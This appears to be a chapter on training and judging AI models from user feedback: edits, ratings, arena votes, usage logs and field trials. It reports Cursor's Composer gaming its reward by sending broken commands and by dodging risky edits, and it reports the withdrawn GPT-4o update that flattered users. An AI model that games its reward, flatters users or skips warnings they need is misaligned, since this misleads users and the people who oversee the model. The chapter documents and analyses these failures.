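Developers can also use edits to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on new examples. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) analysed the best way to do this. The developer starts with a log of past cases, each containing the context *x* (which includes the user's request), the draft *y* and the edited text *y*′. After training on the log, the model writes new drafts for users, and the aim is to keep the total edit distance between these drafts and the users' edited versions low.

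The developer can treat an edit as a target text, a preference pair or a cost:

- With a target text, the model learns to write *y*′ when it receives *x*. Training maximizes the average of log π(*y*′ | *x*), where π(*y*′ | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the post-edit text.
- With a preference pair, the model learns that *y*′ is better than *y*. Training raises the probability of *y*′ relative to *y*, using the model's original probabilities as a baseline.
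- With a cost, a second model learns to predict how much editing a draft will need. The writing model then learns to produce drafts with a low predicted cost, without moving too far from its original behaviour.

Using edits as target texts works well if people edit thoroughly. Suppose that, whatever the draft, a user has at least a probability γ of turning it into the ideal text. Under the team's assumptions about how people edit, they prove that

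distance(post-edit texts, ideal) ≤ (1 − γ) × distance(drafts, ideal)

where distance means how much the probabilities of different texts differ, rather than the number of changed words. If γ is 0.8, at most a fifth of the original distance remains. If γ is 0.1, as much as nine tenths can remain, and a larger log doesn't remove it. For example, an illustrator who fixes the date but leaves a stiff opening sentence has produced a target text with a stiff opening sentence.

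A preference pair only requires the edited text *y*′ to be better than the draft *y*, so it works better with partial edits. But the log has to cover the kinds of text the trained model might write, or the comparisons won't be reliable for judging that text. Learning from the amount of editing needs the least data when that amount follows a simple pattern and the original model already produces good drafts fairly often.

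Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on Gao's summarizing and email tasks. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the text, and Qwen 3 32B simulated the user. They created two training logs for each task, one with a "strong" user who applied every preference in each edit and one with a "weak" user who applied only some of them. The strong user made the edits in all the final tests.

The team also tried two ways of combining the methods. Joint training used target texts and preference pairs at the same time. The switching method kept the three trained models and chose one for each new document. It took the average amount of editing each model's outputs had needed so far, subtracted a bonus that was larger for models it had tried less often, and picked the model with the lowest result. A model that did badly on its first few documents could therefore be used again.

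The table shows the average edit distance as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better. The last column shows how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst case.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's log | Summaries, weak user's log | Emails, strong user's log | Emails, weak user's log | Largest gap from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
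| Target text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Preference pair | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Joint training | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Switching | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

As the theory predicts, training on target texts helped much more with the strong user's log than with the weak user's, which barely improved the summaries. Training on preference pairs worked better than training on target texts with the weak user's log, but with the strong user's log it left the summaries worse than they were without training. This may be partly a technical problem, because models trained on preference pairs tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The team cut off the repetition before measuring the edits.

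The switching method didn't win any of the four tests, but it never failed badly. The same was true when Llama 3.3 70B simulated the user instead. The team recommends switching because it had the smallest worst-case gap, though this was only slightly smaller than joint training's (0.159 compared with 0.161). They didn't test learning from costs because it was too hard to implement.

The users were all simulated and edited only to satisfy their assigned preferences. The theory also assumes that an edit depends only on the context and the draft, but the illustrator's edit depended on a phone call. If many users in a log had added a promised payment date, training on their edited texts could teach the model to add dates that nobody had promised.

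### What clinicians know that the model doesn't

Jeong, Byun and colleagues looked for this problem in medicine, where many clinicians now use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes. They studied 30,000 appointments from institutions across the United States, covering more than 50 specialties between 2023 and 2026. For each appointment, they compared the draft of the clinician's assessment and plan with the version the clinician edited.

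They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed 20 and judged the flag correct in 80% of cases, which gives 45.6% (0.57 × 0.80). With only 20 notes reviewed, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half, and even a third would be a lot of notes to leave unchecked in a training set. The true figure could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out ungrounded edits that the model missed.

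The notes are proprietary. Jeong and Byun did the work as interns at Abridge, which makes AI documentation software, and several co-authors are also affiliated with the company. Abridge therefore has an interest in how people use such data, but researchers could hardly have seen these edits without a vendor's help.

The team used the edits, along with earlier studies, to build a taxonomy that sorts each atomic edit in three ways:

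- A *clinical* edit changes the medical content, while a *non-clinical* edit changes only the style or layout. Clinical edits can correct an error, add something the draft left out, cut something unnecessary, make the wording more specific or change how certain it sounds.
- A *grounded* edit has support in the material the model received, while an *ungrounded* one doesn't. Changing "antibiotics" to "vancomycin" is grounded if the patient's earlier notes name the drug, and ungrounded if only the clinician knew.
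- A *global* edit would suit clinicians in general, while a *personal* one reflects the habits of one clinician or a small group.

Edits that change how certain a note sounds are hard to classify. An added "possible" could correct an overstatement in the draft or record a doubt the clinician never said aloud. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced part of an AI-drafted note, they added hedging more often than they removed it, and that the pattern differed between vendors.

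### Training with and without the ungrounded edits

The team couldn't publish the real edits, so they made a partly synthetic dataset for a related task from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records that approved researchers can access. The task was to summarize what had happened to the patient during each of 5,821 hospital stays, using the notes made before discharge. Three small models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts. The team left out stays whose notes were too long for these models.

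GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written for the same patient. It changed the medical content first, then the style. The edits are therefore simulated, though the medical facts they add come from real clinicians. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the edits and found all of them reasonable.

But these edits were probably heavier than those a busy clinician would make. Qwen's drafts averaged 107 words before editing and 305 afterwards. Some edits may also count as ungrounded only because MIMIC-III lacks a note the clinician had seen.

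The team first trained each model to reproduce the edited summaries as they were. One quality score, from 0 to 1, measured how much a summary's medical terms overlapped with those in the clinician's version. Another, from 1 to 5, measured accuracy and fell when a summary made claims that the patient's notes didn't support.

| Model | Shared medical terms, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
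|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

All three models improved on shared terms, but they also learned to include more unsupported claims, and two other measures of support in the notes fell. A developer who looked only at the shared terms would have missed these problems. The same trends appeared when the team trained the models on the clinicians' own summaries, so GPT-5.5's way of editing can't fully explain them.

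They then had GPT-5.5 label every atomic edit using the taxonomy. One filter undid only the ungrounded clinical edits, and a stricter one also undid the personal edits. After training on either filtered set, Gemma improved on every measure of similarity to the clinicians' summaries, and its claims were at least as well supported by the notes as before. Qwen and Llama generally included more of what the clinicians had written, with little or no loss of support.

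The models did this even though their summaries got longer. Qwen's grew from 109 words before training to 220 with the first filter and 177 with the stricter one. The team also varied how many of the ungrounded edits they removed. As they removed more, the summaries became steadily better supported by the notes, while their similarity to the clinicians' summaries hardly changed.

Nurse practitioners compared the summaries for ten patients. In 80% of cases, they judged the untrained models' summaries better supported than those from models trained without a filter. Summaries from models trained with the first filter were at least as well supported as the untrained models' summaries in 90% of cases, and those from models trained with the stricter filter in 60%. Ten patients are too few to choose between the filters, but the drop in support after unfiltered training is large enough to take seriously.

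The stricter filter also relies on weak labels. GPT-5.5's labels of edits as global or personal matched experts' labels for only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts often disagreed with each other. Its labels of whether Gemma's edits were grounded matched clinicians' labels for 78% of 150 edits. Jeong and colleagues found that their main results largely held when they used Claude Opus 4.8 as the filter instead. But they trained only small models, and training larger ones on the same edits might produce different results.

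Ungrounded edits make poor training targets, but they can help people design the product. If clinicians keep adding the latest lab results, the developer could give the model access to them. If users keep adding what a client said on the phone, the assistant could ask whether they and the client have been in touch since the invoice went out.

### Predicting what users will ask to change

A model that can learn from past edits might also be able to suggest the next one. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tests this with EditRecBench, a benchmark that uses conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT models between April 2023 and July 2025. The benchmark gives a model a conversation up to the point where the assistant has produced something, such as an email or code. The model then makes five guesses at the user's next edit request.

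Another model splits the real request into separate requirements, and a guess counts as correct only if it meets all of them. Extra details are allowed if they don't conflict with the request. On 1,136 test conversations, GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model tested, guessed correctly at least once in five tries 47% of the time, compared with 10% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11% for UserLM-8b, the simulator trained to write users' messages. A fixed list of five popular requests contained a correct guess 17% of the time.

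Requests that added new information were much harder to predict. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate was 18% on these requests and 57% on the rest. In one conversation, the assistant had polished an email asking for a training session. The user then asked to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting, which hadn't come up before. The overall scores imply that about a quarter of the requests in the test added new information.

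Wrong suggestions can be annoying, so Kikuta trained a small model to decide when to show suggestions. At one setting, when GPT-6.1 Sol's suggestions appeared, at least one was correct 62% of the time, up from 47%. But suggestions appeared 72% less often, and users would have seen only 37% of the correct ones.

A real product may not reach even these figures, because every conversation in the benchmark ends with a request for an edit, whereas real users often stop because they are happy with what they have, or for some other reason. Nobody has tested whether the suggestions save time, or whether people click on plausible changes they didn't need. For the late invoice, a useful suggestion might be "Add anything the client has told you about payment", which leaves the illustrator to supply the fact.

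### Code editors that learn from acceptance

Programmers accept or ignore suggestions all day, so code editors collect feedback quickly. Companies that trained their models on this feedback found several ways it could be misleading.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves almost no typing. GitHub also began to track other measures, including how many accepted characters stay in the code, and reports that this number rose by 20% with a newer model. An early version of its training produced long suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

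The code editor Cursor tries to teach its model when to say nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

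so it pays to show the suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible later suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor releases a new version to users and collects their responses within about two hours, then uses them for the next round of training.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of work, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. GitHub reported a similar pattern in November 2025 for a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. It showed suggestions 24.5% less often and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, which implies about 4% fewer accepted suggestions in total. Reducing interruptions is worthwhile, but a reader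 who saw only the rise in acceptance rate might think programmers were getting far more help.

As with CoAuthor, GitHub found that the steps between versions held useful information that finished work leaves out. To train its next-edit feature, it first used pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than a model without the special training. Pull requests don't show the order of the changes, the abandoned attempts or the moments when it was best to suggest nothing. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company, and a model trained on those did better.

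Cursor has since applied its approach to Composer, an agent that makes larger changes to code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with live users, the trained version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users regardless of code quality.

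Composer found ways to raise its reward without helping users. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by sending broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing began to fall steeply before Cursor changed the reward. In the medical tests, models asked too few questions, but Composer's behaviour shows that rewarding more questions isn't enough, because the questions have to get information that the model needs.

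Code that stays in a project may be correct, or nobody may have read it closely, so it can be as hard to interpret as an unedited email. In these accounts, the companies don't report whether programmers finished their work sooner or released fewer bugs.

### The edits that researchers can't see

Outside researchers still have very few real edits to study. CoAuthor's edits are public, but they come from paid writers using a model from before ChatGPT. The users in Gao's and Misra's work were simulated, as were the clinical edits in the MIMIC-III dataset. WildChat contains real requests for changes, but not the changes people made after copying the text into their own documents.

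Privacy makes this hard to fix. A medical note describes a patient, a company's code may be secret, and the illustrator's email reveals that a client hasn't paid. Removing names may not be enough, because other details can still identify someone. To decide whether an edit is ungrounded, a researcher also needs everything the model saw, which might be a patient's whole record or a recording of the appointment. The facts people add are often the most private part of the text, so deleting them would remove the edits researchers most need to study.

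A smaller dataset from volunteers would avoid some of these problems. Volunteers could share drafts and edits from work that isn't confidential, along with what the model had seen and a short explanation of each change. Even a few thousand edits with explanations would let researchers check how often a language model correctly guesses the reason for an edit. Most current methods for filtering edits depend on that guess.

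## Ratings, votes and usage logs from deployed systems

When the illustrator copies the model's draft into an email program, the company that runs the chatbot can no longer see what happens to it. But the company still has the conversation that led to the draft, along with millions of others from people doing real work. No experiment with recruited participants comes near that scale. Some of these records are ratings that users chose to give, and the rest show what users did. All of them are proxy measures, and most have more than one possible explanation.

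| Signal | What it records | Why it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | How someone who chose to rate a reply felt about it at the time | They may have liked the tone, or not noticed a mistake |
| Side-by-side vote | Which of two replies someone preferred | Both may be wrong, or the better-looking one may be |
| Repeat use | The person came back | The first answer may have helped, or the problem may still be there |
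| Follow-up message | The person wanted something more | They may be correcting the model or building on a good answer |
| Abandoned conversation | The messages stopped | They may have got what they needed or given up |

A company that judges its model by repeat use can count a failure as a success. Suppose an illustrator uses the model to write an email asking a client to pay a late invoice. If the client doesn't pay, the illustrator may be back on Monday for a sterner email, but if the client does, the illustrator may not open the app again until the next late invoice.

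### How ratings can rise while results get worse

Suppose 1,000 freelancers each ask a model to check an email before sending it, and 400 of the emails contain a threat that would probably lose the client. The old version of the model warns 300 of those 400 people, while a new, more agreeable version warns only 100. People dislike being told their email is a mistake, so half of those warned give a thumbs-up, compared with 80% of everyone else. For simplicity, assume that everyone leaves a rating and that everyone who is warned removes the threat.

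| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from people who got a warning | 150 of 300 | 50 of 100 |
| Thumbs-up from everyone else | 560 of 700 | 720 of 900 |
| Overall approval | 71% | 77% |
| People who send an email without a threat | 900 | 700 |

Approval rises by 6 points while 200 more people send an email that could lose them a client. More ratings wouldn't help, because the error is systematic. The other signals could also favor the agreeable model. People who got a warning would probably write again to ask for a new version of the sentence, so the agreeable model would seem to finish the job in fewer messages.

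### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several *reward signals* score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and gave the model fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together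 they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The offline tests, which run a model on stored questions about maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with other users'. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than these impressions and released the update. None of the tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

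The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating used to train the model. If users give more thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter and then do well in a test that counts thumbs-up.

User feedback was still of some use as one of the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

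OpenAI then changed its process so that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release even when the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. A sycophancy test should catch the same fault next time, but expert testers are more likely to catch a fault that nobody has identified yet. OpenAI didn't report training the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery they caused.

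### Conversations that users liked and might regret

Anthropic has since looked for a similar conflict in conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for three ways a conversation could weaken someone's independent judgement. It could lead the user to believe something false, to hand their moral judgements to the model, or to let the model take over decisions that depend on the user's own values. Some users, for example, had Claude write their messages to a romantic partner and sent them word for word, and a few later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

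Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations where none of this was likely, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that standard is lenient, since a model that graded every moderate case as mild would also meet it.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The team calculates that at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development. These figures count conversations with a *potential* for harm, because a transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did next.

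To see how users felt about such conversations, the team looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. But approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings can therefore reflect harms that users have noticed, but users who have come to believe something false have no reason to give a bad rating for it.

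The comparison doesn't prove that the risky replies caused the extra approval. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who come to a chatbot for reassurance may rate it highly whatever it writes. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to the model.

The people who leave ratings can also change over time. The share of rated conversations with these risks rose during 2025, most sharply around June. Newer Claude models may have played a part, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The team also points out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users leave fewer thumbs-downs for that reason, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample. The share could therefore rise even if ordinary use stayed the same.

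Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people would prefer, and use its scores as a reward. They don't usually train directly on raw ratings. Sharma's team tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite replies that weaken the user's judgement. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Selecting replies this way didn't change the rate of such replies much, so the preference model neither shared the full bias of users' thumbs ratings nor corrected for it.

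Repeat use looks even worse as a goal in this study, because some of the most dependent users would score very well on retention. The team describes people who consulted Claude compulsively, across 40 to 300 or more exchanges, about everything from medical problems to whether to shower or eat first. Some kept returning after saying they meant to act on their own.

### How an arena turns votes into a ranking

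Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, asks users to compare two replies, whereas a thumbs-up rates only one. Visitors write their own prompts, get replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote.

Ranking the models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a score *R* and chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. On the usual scale,

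chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>) / 400))

so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its votes against the other, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. The illustrator could reasonably ignore a 20-point lead, since they would prefer the lower-ranked model's draft almost half the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the Chatbot Arena ranking using records of about two million votes on 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4.

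Private testing could inflate a score through luck alone. Suppose a company submits 27 identical versions of a model and chance typically moves each score by 10 points. The highest score would be about 20 points too high. With enough votes per version to cut the typical error to 2 points, it would be only about 4 points too high.

The size of this error became the main point of dispute. The operators replied that only the released model appears in the ranking and, The Decoder reports, denied that submitting several versions automatically gives an advantage. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical rebuttal, objects that the paper's simulated gain of 100 points depended entirely on how much random variation the simulation assumed. In the rebuttal's own simulation, the scores of 50 identical submissions differed negligibly.

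That answers the point about luck, but companies don't submit identical versions. A company that tries 27 different styles can learn which one voters like, and more votes make that preference clearer. Willison complained that the operators' first reply didn't address the strong incentive companies have to tailor models to the ranking when they can discard their lower scores. This problem had already come up that month with Llama 4, because the version on the site was an experimental one that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison, the operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They released more than 2,000 of that version's head-to-head results and added the public version of the model to the site.

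Singh's team also found that companies with closed models got far more data from the site. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. In an experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts. Companies with more of the data could therefore tune their models to arena visitors' questions, which may differ from those of illustrators or nurses.

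LMArena's operators said some of these figures were wrong. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they wrote that open models made up 40.9% of the arena, not the 8.8% they attributed to the paper. Much of the difference comes from which models are counted as open. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers don't release everything used to build them. Together these make 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

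The paper also reports that the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. These removals affect the scores as well as fairness, because two models that were never matched directly can only be compared through shared opponents, and each removal leaves fewer of those.

Both sides have a stake in the argument. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. It recommends publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting each company to about three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would let outsiders work out how much the choice of version matters.

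Even a perfectly run arena would measure only which of two replies a visitor preferred after reading both. A visitor who asks for an email to a late-paying client, for example, votes before sending it, so the vote can't reflect whether the email got the client to pay.

### What people use chatbots for

Usage studies count what people ask for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, and programming was a small share. In Sharma's sample of Claude conversations from December 2025, software development accounted for about 40%. The two studies used different categories, but a gap this large suggests that the products attract different people, so findings about one may not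 apply to the other.

Usage comparisons also depend on the unit counted. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the study of OpenAI's agent Codex compared it with ChatGPT by number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An agent can work by itself for hours (OpenAI, *How agents are transforming work*, 2026), so the small share of people who use Codex can account for a much larger share of the tokens.

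Heavy use is decent evidence that people expect a model to help them, especially if they pay for it. It doesn't show whether the model did help, so companies have started using models to judge this from the transcripts.

### Judging success from the transcript

A transcript sometimes contains firm evidence, such as code that passes its tests or a user's report that the fix worked. Often it contains only a "thanks" or no evidence, so the judge has to guess or leave the case out.

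OpenAI has applied this method to its own research staff, who hand much of their work to coding agents. According to its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken to do them. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and didn't plot any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

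Leaving out unclear cases can change the success rate a lot. Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are unclear. The reported success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with an updated method. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimates that agents completed 23% without human help in March and 46% in October. The rate varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

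OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could raise the average success rate even if the agents stayed the same. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. A team that delegates equal numbers of each would see a success rate of 52%. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the tasks, the rate would rise to about 66%. Researchers benefit from learning which tasks an agent can do, but this doesn't make the agent itself better. Comparing the same mix of tasks in both months would help separate better delegation from better agents.

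The estimate also counts a task as completed only if nobody stepped in, so a job that needed one quick correction isn't included in the 46%. As with GDPval, completing a three-hour task doesn't necessarily save three hours, and some of the tasks may be ones nobody would have bothered to do before. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed for the report still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

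Other companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

OpenAI has some evidence from outside the transcripts. Its September report shows fewer posts in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. The company knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions, which suggests that agents answered many of them. People often ask colleagues only when they're stuck, so this decline may be better evidence of usefulness than a classifier's output. In the November report's survey of 101 people, the median respondent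 said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months, which is striking, although the choice was hypothetical.

### What happens outside the log

A usage log records only what happened, so it can't show whether a user would have done better without the model, for example by making a phone call instead. An A/B test gives part of the answer by comparing two versions of a model on similar users. But it doesn't compare either version with having no model, and it can measure only what the company records.

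People who leave also drop out of the averages. Imagine that 60 of 100 new users are happy with a model. If the other 40 leave within a month, satisfaction rises from 60% to 100% without any change to the model. A company can avoid this mistake by following everyone who joined in the same month, including those who stopped using the model. But it would have to contact the people who left to find out whether they switched to a rival, went back to doing the work themselves, or no longer had the problem.

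The most important events usually happen after the chat. Sharma's team found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values. They treat both figures as lower bounds, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the model. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed a user who asked for advice on Monday and described the result in a new chat on Friday. Linking conversations would reveal some of these results but reduce users' privacy. A short question a week later, such as "Did the client pay?", would reveal others if enough people answered. Measuring effects on well-being requires trials that follow people over time.

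### Who can study the data

Most of these records stay with the companies that make the models. The companies have good reasons to keep conversations private, but this means they decide which results to publish while having an interest in how those results look. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published findings that embarrassed them, but outsiders can't check what they left out.

Arena is more open than most sources of this kind of data. LMArena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, which is largely why Singh's team could audit the site. But about 1.9 million of the votes they used came without the prompts, and they had to scrape another 5,800 matchups from the site.

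Outside researchers sometimes get access by working with a company. The Codex study had co-authors from Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. In both cases, readers have to rely on what the company agreed to share.

Companies can make their results easier to compare without releasing any conversations. Sharma's team published its prompts and grading rules, so OpenAI or Google could run the same analysis on their own users' conversations and report the rates. An outside group could check the grading on chats donated by volunteers, although volunteers may leave out the ones they regret.

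## Field experiments on work

Usage logs can't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. When Epoch AI, a research organization, studied engineers who use coding agents, it had language models estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. It treats the implied time saving as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

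Field experiments provide the missing comparison by randomly assigning who may use AI, or for which tasks, while people do their ordinary jobs. Suppose the illustrator flips a coin before each of the next 40 emails and uses the chatbot only when it lands heads. Awkward clients and bad days will be split about equally between the two groups of emails, so any difference in average writing time comes from either the chatbot or luck. A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and if that range includes zero, luck alone could explain the result.

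### What to assign and what to measure

Researchers can randomize tasks, people or teams. Randomizing tasks needs the fewest participants, because each person provides their own comparison, but people may leave out of the study the tasks they would hate to do by hand. Randomizing people gives them months to reorganize their work around the tool, which is also time for any loss of skill to appear. But workers differ so much that a modest effect is hard to detect without hundreds or thousands of them. Randomizing teams also accounts for colleagues who share tips or review each other's AI-written code, but few companies have enough similar teams.

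The choice of outcome matters just as much. Counting output is easy, but *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) points out that AI can raise the count without any more work getting done. It may write longer code that does the same thing, or lead programmers to split one change into several. Measuring the time taken on a task defined in advance avoids this problem, but misses changes in quality and the benefit of switching to different tasks.

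METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates how much the choice can matter with the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, each document and each pull request takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time for pull requests, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests a day.

| Question | Calculation | Gain |
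|---|---|---|
| How much faster is the old day's work? | 8 hours without AI, 6 with it | 33% |
| How much more valuable is the new day's work? | √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) | 41% |
| How much faster is the new day's work? | 12 hours without AI, 8 with it | 50% |

The middle row assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so a lot of code with no documents is worth little. If AI instead cut the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the three gains would be 67%, 124% and 200%. Two careful studies of the same engineer could therefore report gains that differ by a factor of three.

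The last figure is the highest because it counts as saved all the time that the new tasks would have taken by hand, even if nobody would have done them that way. METR calls a job that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, the illustrator might make an animated thank-you card for every client who pays on time, which would once have taken a day but is hardly worth a day's income. METR's ordering of the three gains also assumes that people know where AI speeds them up, and its own first trial casts doubt on that assumption.

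### METR's trial in early 2025

Becker and colleagues ran this trial with 16 programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each task. This order prevented them from defining a task differently once they knew which tools they would have. On 136 tasks they could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 they had to work without generative AI. They recorded their own time, including any spent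 on changes reviewers requested.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The team adjusted this figure for difficulty because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, according to the programmers' estimates. The raw averages differed by 34%.

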